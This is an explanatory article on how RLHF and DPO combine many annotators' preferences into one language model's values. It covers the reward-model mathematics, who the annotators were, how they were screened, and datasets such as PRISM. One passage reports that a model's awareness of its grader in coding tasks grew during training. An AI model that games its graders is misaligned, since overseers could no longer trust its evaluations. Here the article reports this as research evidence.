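# How RLHF combines many people's preferences into one language model's values

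## How human comparisons train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Usually, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices, train a second model to predict them, and adjust the language model so that the second model gives its answers high scores. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, later on text summaries, and by 2022 on models meant to follow almost any kind of instruction.

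The people who make the choices often disagree, but the second model gives each answer a single score. Training settles their disagreements by a rule that nobody explicitly chose. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue that fitting a score to people who really disagree is both statistical estimation and a way of combining their preferences into a collective one. When developers do this without stating a rule, it is called implicit aggregation.

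### From pretrained model to assistant

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a large share of the internet, a stage called pretraining. This gives it wide knowledge but no particular inclination to be useful. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want the model to know about the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers.

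*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is one of the fullest public accounts of what comes next. It describes how OpenAI turned the pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors. OpenAI started with supervised fine-tuning, in which the contractors wrote good answers to prompts and the model learned to imitate them. This training set held about 13,000 prompts.

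Annotators (the people whose judgments of model answers go into training) then ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each pair of answers in a ranking yields one comparison, which is a record that an annotator preferred one answer to another for the same prompt. A ranking of four answers therefore yields six comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

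OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The team built it from the fine-tuned language model by replacing the last layer, which produces words, with one that produces a score. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the language model had 175 billion, because larger reward models needed more computing power and were sometimes unstable during training.

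The last step needed no human labels. The language model answered a prompt from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) made high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers, though most of OpenAI's comparisons used answers from the supervised versions. Annotators preferred answers from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

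### The score behind the choices

Annotators pick winners and don't assign scores, so developers need an assumption that links the two. The common choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B for prompt $x$ at

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here $r(x,A)$ is the reward of answer A, $r(x,B)$ is the reward of answer B, $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's reward is higher by 1, A's chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%.

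The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predictions, so a reward of 3 means nothing without another answer's reward to compare it with. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the rewards so that the answers their contractors had written averaged zero.

To fit the reward model, developers minimise the logistic loss:

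$$L(r) = -\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\,\in\,D} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The sum runs over every comparison in the collection $D$, where $y_w$ is the answer that won the comparison and $y_l$ is the one that lost. A comparison adds about 0.13 to the total if the winner scores 2 points above the loser, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points below. Training changes the reward model's parameters to lower the total, which means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Because the reward model is a neural network that takes text as input, it can also score answers that no annotator saw.

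Pairs from one ranking resemble each other, and when OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. OpenAI instead trained on the pairs from each prompt together and divided their total loss by the number of pairs, so that a ranking of nine answers counts about as much as a ranking of four.

### Training against the reward

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. They don't simply maximise reward. They maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

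$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, first over prompts $x$ and then over the policy's answers $y$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's probability for the same answer, averaged over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers.

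The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference model, and a small one lets the reward dominate. (Some papers, including the survey by Halpern and colleagues, use the same letter for the inverse, so that a large value there means a weak penalty.)

The penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kind the reward model learned from, because the reward model's scores become unreliable far from them. Without the penalty, the policy can also end up giving only one high-scoring answer to each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at each token, the word-sized unit in which a model writes. In their main version, they also mixed in some ordinary pretraining to stop the model from getting worse at other language tasks.

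If training could reach the exact optimum, the policy would take a simple form:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. The trained policy is therefore the reference model reweighted by reward. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and one has a reward 1 point higher, the trained policy is about 2.7 times as likely to produce that answer as the other at $\beta = 1$, and about 7.4 times as likely at $\beta = 0.5$.

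### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this formula also works backwards. Take logarithms and rearrange, and the reward becomes a function of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains goes straight into the logistic loss:

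$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\,\in\,D} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons as RLHF but has no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Each training step raises the probability of the winning answer and lowers that of the losing one, and the step is larger when the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. Without that weighting, training could cause the model to degenerate. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or beat it on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

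DPO changes little about whose preferences prevail. It still has a reward, implied by how far the policy has moved from the reference model on each answer, and its loss still adds up everyone's comparisons under the Bradley–Terry assumption. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a reward written this way can represent any set of preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can express.

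### Where the pooling happens

The loss uses only the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response from each comparison, not the annotator's identity. It can be written as a sum over annotators and then over each annotator's comparisons, but the reward $r(x,y)$ is the same function for all of them, so shuffling the names on the records doesn't change the total. An annotator who completes twice as many tasks has roughly twice the weight.

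When two annotators make opposite choices about the same pair of answers, no reward can fit both, so training produces a compromise. For a single pair, the best fit is the gap in reward at which each answer's predicted probability of being preferred equals the share of comparisons in which annotators chose it. Across many answers, the rewards rank the answers by a voting rule called the Borda count.

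In the Bradley–Terry model, such a split occurs because everyone shares one underlying reward but sometimes picks the lower-scoring answer by chance. Halpern and colleagues describe this as treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. That works well enough where people mostly agree and the remaining differences are slips. But if 80 of 100 records favour answer A, the fitted reward is the same whether they come from 100 like-minded people who each choose A 80% of the time or from 80 people who always choose A and 20 who never do.

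*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a comparison but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. The main example here is the annotator's identity. Another is the instruction the annotator was following, for instance when developers merge comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness.

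In their hypothetical example of the problem, a company builds a chatbot to advise high-school students on getting into college and trains it with RLHF on feedback from its own customers. The company asks them, among other things, whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most of the customers come from high-income families, have no use for the grant, and prefer other content.

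In a slightly simplified version, the chatbot has two candidate answers to a general question about planning for college. One explains the grant, and the other uses that space for something else. Out of every 100 users, 80 have a high income and prefer the answer without the grant. The other 20 have a low income and need the grant information to work out how they can afford college. Each user compares the two answers once and chooses the one that is better for them. The company ends up with 80 records favoring the answer without the grant and 20 favoring the answer with it, and none of them includes the user's income.

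The reward model trained on these records gives a higher score to the answer that omits the grant, and training then makes that answer more common for everybody. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the result as a small gain for the majority and a large loss for the low-income students. The loss function reflects only that there were fewer of these students, not how much they lost. If the students had stated their family income in the prompt, the context would no longer be hidden, and the same method could learn to give different answers to different students.

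### Preferences and values

The 80 users picked the answer without a paragraph they had no use for, which doesn't show that they value other things above financial aid for the poor. Many of them might well vote to expand the grant. A preference between two answers is a choice in one situation, while a value is a more general standard that a person would apply across many situations and could offer as a reason. The comparison doesn't record why an annotator chose an answer, which may have been for its accuracy, tone, length or moral stance.

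Annotators' choices also depend on their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first during InstructGPT's training, even when a request was potentially harmful, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same contractor could therefore prefer one answer during training and another during evaluation without any change in values. The team wrote that the procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly its contractors and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) surveyed 95 papers on learning from feedback in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* and concluded that it was still unclear how best to collect and use feedback, especially on highly subjective preferences and values.

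Still, a model trained on preferences gives answers that seem to come from values. If the college chatbot doesn't mention the grant to any user, its answers put one group's convenience ahead of another group's needs, even though no user stated that priority. Expressed values are the value judgments and priorities that appear in a model's answers, whether or not anyone held them.

### Human comparisons in current training

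Since InstructGPT, laboratories have added other sources of training signal. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model judges the answers in place of a person, usually using a written rubric. Some developers also write general principles that the model should follow. For tasks like programming, software can often check the result directly, for example by running tests.

Anthropic's documents show that human comparisons remain in use alongside these. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, lists both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback among its techniques, and data-labelling services and paid contractors among its sources of data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June, no longer names RLHF in its account of training. Instead, it describes the aim of producing an assistant whose behaviour fits the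 values in Claude's constitution, the company's written statement of how the model should act. But the same card reports that crowd workers help to improve the models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 repeats that wording. A separate Anthropic notice on how it trains models explains that human reviewers evaluate several responses to a prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy, and that these evaluations are used in reinforcement learning.

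So the disappearance of the term RLHF from the later cards is only weak evidence that Anthropic has stopped using it. There is also evidence that Mythos 5 was trained on graded tasks. Anthropic measured how aware the model was of its grader in coding environments, and found that this awareness increased during training. Automatic checks are easiest in coding, though a grader can also be another language model.

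OpenAI discloses less about comparisons. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) says that reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason, and that reasoning helps it follow OpenAI's guidelines and policies. OpenAI partly attributes the model's better alignment to changes in "grading during reinforcement learning", but the card's account of data and training doesn't mention people comparing answers. The card for the earlier GPT-5.6 lists information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among the training data, which could mean written answers, comparisons or both.

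OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a further document required by European law, lists data made by vendors and experienced professionals, users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT (subject to opt-outs), and synthetic data from the company's earlier models. It doesn't mention preference comparisons or the people who might have made them.

Developers who use written principles or AI graders still have to decide how to combine people's preferences. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is made by combining people's views about principles, and that someone must still use judgment when two principles conflict. An AI grader's scores reflect the choices of whoever wrote its rubric.

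In their accounts of how they trained these models, Anthropic and OpenAI don't say how many human comparisons they used, what kinds of people supplied them, or how much weight the comparisons carry against AI graders and automatic checks. They also don't say whether they fit a Bradley–Terry reward model, use DPO or do something else, or whether they record which annotator made which choice. In *Behold Mythos!* (2026), the education company DeepLearning.AI listed the training data and methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed. The mathematics of pooling applies to some of what shapes current assistants' behavior, but outsiders therefore can't tell how much. Practice at Google, Meta and the makers of open-weight models may differ.

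## Who supplies the comparisons and who is missing

Laboratories gave some of their most detailed descriptions of annotators in papers from 2020 to 2022. The models in those papers are out of date, but the papers show how ordinary hiring decisions, such as which freelance website to use, determine whose choices a reward model learns from.

### The early annotator pools

OpenAI hired the 40 or so contractors behind InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues sent them a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. Half of the respondents were men and 44% were women. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, or about four people, and Americans 17%. Roughly three-quarters were under 35, and nobody was 65 or older. Nine in ten had a university degree. About half of the contractors didn't reply, so the shares for the whole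 team could be quite different.

OpenAI's customers wrote four-fifths of the prompts for the reward model, and the contractors wrote the rest. The customers were an unusual group too, since for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. About 96% of the data, and possibly more than 99%, was in English. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor judge each comparison, so the data rarely shows where two contractors would have disagreed.

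*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons for an early assistant. The company paid US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and hired freelancers on Upwork. At an early stage, roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data. Anthropic published the demographics of 28 "select" workers it kept on. Nineteen were White, three Asian, one Black and one Hispanic, and 20 had a degree.

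*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compares its participants with several early groups of annotators. The table draws mainly on its figures and includes the annotators for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's earlier project on text summaries, and for a 2022 study by Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind.

| Annotators | Survey answers | Main countries | White | Aged 55 or over |
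|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries | 21 | US 60% | 43% | 10% (50 or over) |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | 19 | Philippines 22%, Bangladesh 22%, US 17% | 32% | 5% |
| Anthropic, select workers | 28 | US 100% | 68% | 0% |
| Anthropic, general workers | 115 | US 100% | 82% | 16% |
| DeepMind, Glaese and colleagues | 533 | UK 100% | 81% | 12% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | US 26%, UK 23% | 65% | 20% |

These pools are biased in different ways. InstructGPT's respondents were mostly Asian, and Anthropic's workers all lived in the United States. But the pools often skew towards younger and more educated people. Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to provoke harmful answers for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), and 66% of them had a degree, against 33% of the US population. Google's *LaMDA* (2022), a chatbot trained on people's ratings rather than comparisons, also had too many raters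 aged 25 to 34.

A group's preferences can be missing from the comparisons because nobody recruited its members, because other participants outnumbered them, or because screening removed them. Each cause needs a different remedy. Wider advertising, for instance, doesn't help people who then fail the screening test.

### People removed by screening

OpenAI wanted annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text. Ouyang and colleagues put candidates through four checks. In the first two, they looked for about 75% agreement between the candidates and themselves on which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers. They also graded candidates' responses to delicate prompts, with 6 out of 7 as a rough pass mark. Because OpenAI couldn't legally hire by demographic group, they instead asked candidates for which topics or cultural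 groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

A candidate may disagree with the researchers about what is offensive because they were careless or because they have a different upbringing or religion, and the agreement score is the same in both cases. Ouyang and colleagues describe the people they hired but not the ones they turned down, so outsiders can't check whether the test removed some groups more than others.

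Agreement rates give some indirect evidence about whether screening removed many dissenters. OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them, and used this group only for evaluation. Its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened annotators. If screening had removed many dissenters, the screened group should have agreed more often than the unscreened one. But only about 7% of the reward model's training prompts had sensitive content, so even sharp disagreement over those would barely change the overall average.

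Anthropic's researchers spot-checked crowdworkers' writing rather than testing for agreement, because they guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its answers. The researchers later found that they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Selecting for writing could also favour younger writers without anyone intending it. Eighteen of the 115 general workers were 55 or over, but none of the 28 select workers were. These numbers are too small to prove that the spot-checks caused the difference.

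Removing people from the data can also change the majority view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, filtered out the least consistent annotators, and the majority view of what was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

Whether an agreement test makes sense depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possibilities. Annotators may extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority over the system's behaviour as representatives of the population. Designers who only want their own views extended can reasonably reject annotators who disagree with them. But annotators who represent a divided population should disagree with one another, and a test that penalises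 disagreement defeats the purpose of consulting them. OpenAI's screening mixed these two roles, because it looked for sensitivity to many groups' preferences but measured it partly by agreement with a few researchers.

### Annotators of current models

Anthropic and OpenAI disclose little about who supplies comparisons for their current models. The 2025 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes the datasets for the most popular models to professional workforces. It adds that RLHF data often combine paid work with consumer feedback, and lists the demographics of the people involved among the field's open questions.

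Specialists can judge answers that a layperson can't check, such as medical advice or a mathematical proof. In Coyne's terms, they are good sources of evidence about facts. But their expertise doesn't make them representative. When a doctor compares two answers about chemotherapy, that one comparison gives the reward model both medical knowledge and a doctor's view of how blunt to be with a dying patient.

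Ordinary users may also supply comparisons. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes user feedback as an input to the reward model in the next round of training, though this is an outsider's inference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a paper with the same title as the textbook, notes that by January 2024 ChatGPT users in 193 countries could give feedback, and treats this as a significant gain in diversity. We can't tell from that figure who gives feedback, and people who don't use the product or never rate its answers have no influence this way.

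Open recruitment can produce a very narrow group of annotators. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a project in which more than 13,000 volunteers contributed data in 35 languages. Of these annotators, 89% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Every paid pool in the table had a much smaller share of men.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025, found that academic researchers substantially underreport annotators' pay, demographics, training and agreement with one another. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which had no agreement statistics in their methods sections. Without these statistics, readers can't tell whether annotators nearly all agreed or were almost evenly split.

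### Languages, regions and beliefs

Some groups are missing because nobody recruited them. Anthropic tried Mechanical Turk workers from outside the United States and found their data considerably worse in spot-checks, though it did not study the difference systematically. It limited the work to people based in the US, which excluded most of the world's population.

Language is another barrier. PRISM was meant to widen participation, but all of its participants spoke English and 59% were native speakers. *IndoPref* (2025), a set of comparisons in Indonesian, had only a few annotators from a relatively narrow range of backgrounds. Even when researchers deliberately recruit across languages, the sample can be demographically skewed. Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), needed a second round of recruitment for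 this reason.

A dataset can also include a region without representing most of its people. Of the 118 PRISM participants born in Africa, 91 were born in South Africa, and 47 of the 50 born in the Middle East were from Israel. Only 60 participants, or 4%, were born in the rest of Asia, where more than half of humanity lives. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a reanalysis of PRISM, calls the dataset a step forward in diversity but "far from enough".

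The published demographics for InstructGPT and Anthropic's early assistant don't include religion. Kirk and colleagues did ask about it, and found that half of their participants were non-religious, a third were Christian, and 31 people, or 2%, described themselves as Muslim. About a quarter of the world's population is Muslim, and 31 people can't represent the range of views among Muslims.

Recruiting religious annotators doesn't guarantee that their judgment reaches the data. Ahmed (2026), in *The disciplinary soul of AI*, watched three Hindu and three Muslim annotators in Bangladesh score more than 4,000 online posts about religious conflict for toxicity, from 1 to 10. One post said that hijab and peace don't go together, and that the reader must choose one and ban the other. An annotator recognised this as a threat to eliminate a community, of a kind that had come before real violence.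 But the rules limited her to judging whether the post explicitly threatened bodily harm or attacked a named group, which pushed her towards a score of 2 or 3. These labels were for content moderation in a single small project, but annotators who compare a model's answers also work under instructions that somebody else wrote.

Three of Anthropic's 28 select workers reported difficulty with hearing, vision or mobility, which is a reasonable share of the group but far too few people to show what disabled users prefer. Older people are also scarce. Neither the InstructGPT respondents nor the select workers included anyone over 64, and PRISM had 106 participants aged 65 or more. The published demographics for all three groups leave out political views, so they can't show whether a model's political leanings come from those of its annotators.

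### How the choice of people changes the ranking

Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM to link people's ratings to who they were. They recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, in November and December 2023. They aimed for 300 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, they ran 33 studies, one per country, with quotas to stop Europe and North America from dominating the rest of the sample. The 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38.

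Each participant filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted a model to behave. They disagreed about how important it was for a model to reflect their values, with an average rating of 54 on a scale from 0 to 100 and answers spread widely on both sides. But most thought it important that a model be factual, fluent and helpful.

Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 went on to talk to models. Kirk and colleagues asked them to hold two conversations about anything they liked, two about something that mattered to their values, and two about something controversial in their community. The opening message of each conversation drew up to four answers from a set of 21 models. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100, without being told what a good answer was. They then continued with the model they had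 rated highest. The study collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers, each linked to the profile of the person who rated it. Such records remain rare, and *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up on personalised training, used PRISM because few other datasets had the necessary features.

To rank the models, the researchers counted how often each model beat each of the others, treating score differences of up to five points as ties. They then simulated a walk from model to model that tends to move towards winners, and ranked the models by how much time the walk spent on each. The order changed when they restricted the data to particular groups. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants from the US. In Asia, a small Llama model fell seven places, and in Africa a small Mistral model rose seven. The order also changed with the subject of conversation. Zephyr, an open model, did well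 on controversial topics but not in unguided conversations, and the opposite was true of Claude 2.

Part of this movement is probably chance. When the researchers drew random groups of 100 participants, the top ten models scored nearly the same, and their order was noisy. The Asian group was smaller still, so a model's rise or fall of seven places in one region may be weak evidence of regional taste. The result is much better grounds for caution about small pools of annotators, such as those behind InstructGPT and most of Anthropic's early data, which each had 40 or fewer people.

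Another PRISM experiment tested who benefits from the choice of participants. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly picked a small group at random, took the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. They used groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the representative samples, and groups of 100 who were all male, all White or all at least 45 years old. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the population badly. In the US, all-male groups also chose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by mixed groups of the same size.

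The result for the all-White groups shows what happens to people who take part but are outnumbered. The models chosen by 100 White Americans suited the US sample as a whole slightly better than those chosen by 100 representative Americans. But they suited non-White Americans worse. White people were the majority of the sample, so the average mostly reflected how satisfied they were, and it could rise while the minority lost out. A developer who checked only the average would have concluded that the all-White panel was the better one.

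Participants in this experiment chose among finished models from 2023, and Kirk and colleagues didn't train a separate model for each group on its ratings. Ali and colleagues have since found that the annotators' demographic make-up can also change the behaviour of a model trained on their judgments.

### Which topics the comparisons cover

Even a well-chosen group can influence only the kinds of answers it sees. Of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, 7.7% asked for opinionated content and 1.1%, or about 365 prompts, asked for a moral judgment. Most of those 365 were each judged by only one contractor. On moral questions, the reward model therefore depended on very few people's choices, or on whatever carried over from comparisons about other things.

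In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) tried to measure which human values such datasets contain. They drew up seven categories of values from the philosophical literature, and a team of five people assigned one category to each of 6,501 records from Anthropic's public comparison data. The five agreed well with one another on a trial set of 200 records. Information seeking, which meant wanting facts for an immediate purpose, accounted for 37% of the records, and wisdom and knowledge for 31%. Duty and accountability accounted for 10%, civility and tolerance for 8%, empathy for 6%, well-being for 6%, and justice and the rights of people and animals for 3%.

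The team then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to three full datasets. Justice and rights made up 1.8% of Anthropic's data, 0.2% of Alpaca GPT-4 (a set of instructions with model-written answers), and 0.04% of the comparisons for WebGPT (an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web). Obi and colleagues conclude that the data underrepresent social and civic values, and that this may limit how well a model handles situations that call for them.

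The audit is better evidence about which topics the data covers than about which values annotators preferred. In Anthropic's data, the classifier found wisdom and knowledge in 33.84% of the chosen versions and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights in 1.76% of both. If annotators had systematically favoured answers that expressed a particular value, its share should have been higher among the chosen versions. The shares may also match because the two versions of a record are identical up to the last answer and the classifier used at most 128 tokens, so in long records it may never have reached the part that differed. For WebGPT, the researchers classified each question with the first of its two answers, whether or not that answer was preferred.

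A record's category also doesn't show which position the annotator took. One record under justice and rights is about whether it is acceptable to hit a dog, and it would belong there whichever answer the annotator chose. Obi and colleagues also found that some chosen answers were offensive, such as a proposal to rename women in reply to a question about making society less beneficial to them. Such an answer may have won only because the alternative was worse, since the annotator must choose one even when both are bad. The audit does indicate that Anthropic's annotators had few opportunities to express a preference about justice, so adding more people from neglected groups wouldn't by itself have told the company much about those groups' views on justice.

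### Whether a representative sample is enough

A developer could recruit annotators who match the population exactly by age, sex, region, religion and so on, and give them a good range of topics. This may still not be enough, because a minority in the population will also be a minority in an accurate sample. In the college chatbot example, every user took part, and the low-income students still lost out. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly notes that finished models can match the overall spread of opinion in a population while consistently misrepresenting particular groups.

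Demographic quotas also assume that members of a group can represent one another's views. A 2024 survey of young Malaysians by the pollster Merdeka Center found that 49% favoured special privileges for Malays and indigenous peoples, while 48% preferred equal treatment. Among young Malays, 73% supported the privileges. A young Malay annotator chosen at random would therefore have about a one in four chance of not holding the view the quota was meant to include.

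In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for multiple acceptable answers within one country. They recruited 20 Malaysians from different ethnic groups to judge three answers to each of 107 prompts. Three people judged the answers to each prompt, and they could accept as many as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three judges. In some of these cases, the answers reflected different but reasonable points of view. For example, a person asked when Malaysia became independent might say 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

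The 79% figure can't show that the answers appealed to distinct cultural groups. The judges accepted 65% of all the answers, and if each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of distinct appeal, though the sample is very small. The study does show that people often find more than one answer acceptable, which a forced choice between two answers doesn't record.

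PRISM also found that participants who asked nearly identical questions still differed in which answers they preferred. One such group was seven religious and seven non-religious people who all asked whether God exists. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared with three others picked at random. Choosing different annotators could not have identified a single model that most of these people preferred to all the rest.

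There is also evidence that demographics sometimes matter little. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked ten people for each everyday scenario to pick the better of two actions. Every demographic group chose actions showing a given trait at a similar rate, although most participants lived in the US or UK. Where groups have the same average, changing the demographic quotas won't change the result, and it won't resolve any disagreement within each group.

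Having many annotators from a demographic group doesn't guarantee that the group influences a model. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, found that models' judgments were consistently far from those of its largest demographic group of annotators, which had 169 members. The study suggests that this is partly because the web text used in pretraining underrepresents some regions and languages. It is only indirect evidence about RLHF because it didn't concern comparisons of answers.

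Representative sampling still helps prevent results that depend on who happens to be in a small pool, as the PRISM experiments show. Coyne also argues that annotators can claim to decide on behalf of a population only if they are a random or representative selection from it. But someone has to choose how to combine their views. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that when a text disproportionately affects a minority, developers may want to give more weight to annotators from that minority. To do this, developers must know which annotators belong to the group and decide how much more their choices should count.

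## How judgments become training labels

Each comparison record contains the annotator's choice and sometimes a rough measure of its strength, such as "slightly better". The choice's meaning depends on the question the developer asked and the answers the annotator saw. If several people judged the same pair, the label also depends on how the developer combined their votes.

### What annotators can express

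The wording of a question signals whose standard annotators should apply. Coyne compares several wordings. "Which best fits company policy?" asks annotators to apply the developer's standard, while "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" asks them to estimate how others would react. Asking whether the system should be able to produce an answer at all calls for their own decision. Someone who enjoys a crude joke but expects most people to dislike it could honestly answer these questions differently.

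Annotators can also read the same word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Their votes then conflict even if all three would agree on which answer is more informative. Asking each of them twice wouldn't reveal the problem, because each applies their own reading consistently. Clearer instructions would reduce this kind of disagreement, but not disagreement between annotators who understand the question the same way and want different things.

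The format in which annotators give their judgments also affects the labels. InstructGPT's contractors ranked several answers. Annotators for MultiPref, a public dataset, choose the better of two answers and mark it as clearly or slightly better, or call a tie. Annotators for HelpSteer2, a dataset from Nvidia, score each answer from 1 to 5, and researchers infer the preference from the difference between the scores. These formats don't always produce the same winner. Psychologists have found that people sometimes choose one option over another but give the other a higher rating.

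Annotators also can't choose an answer they aren't shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model that writes the candidate answers never produces the religious reply, annotators who would prefer it can't record that preference in the dataset, however many of them there are.

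The researchers, most of them at Meta, tested how much variety models offer. The polling company YouGov recruited about 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose the best of four answers to each. The researchers prepared three of the answers by hand, one at each end of a value dimension and one in between. The fourth was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model.

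Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. The researchers also had 21 models answer the same prompts freely and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the two dimensions.

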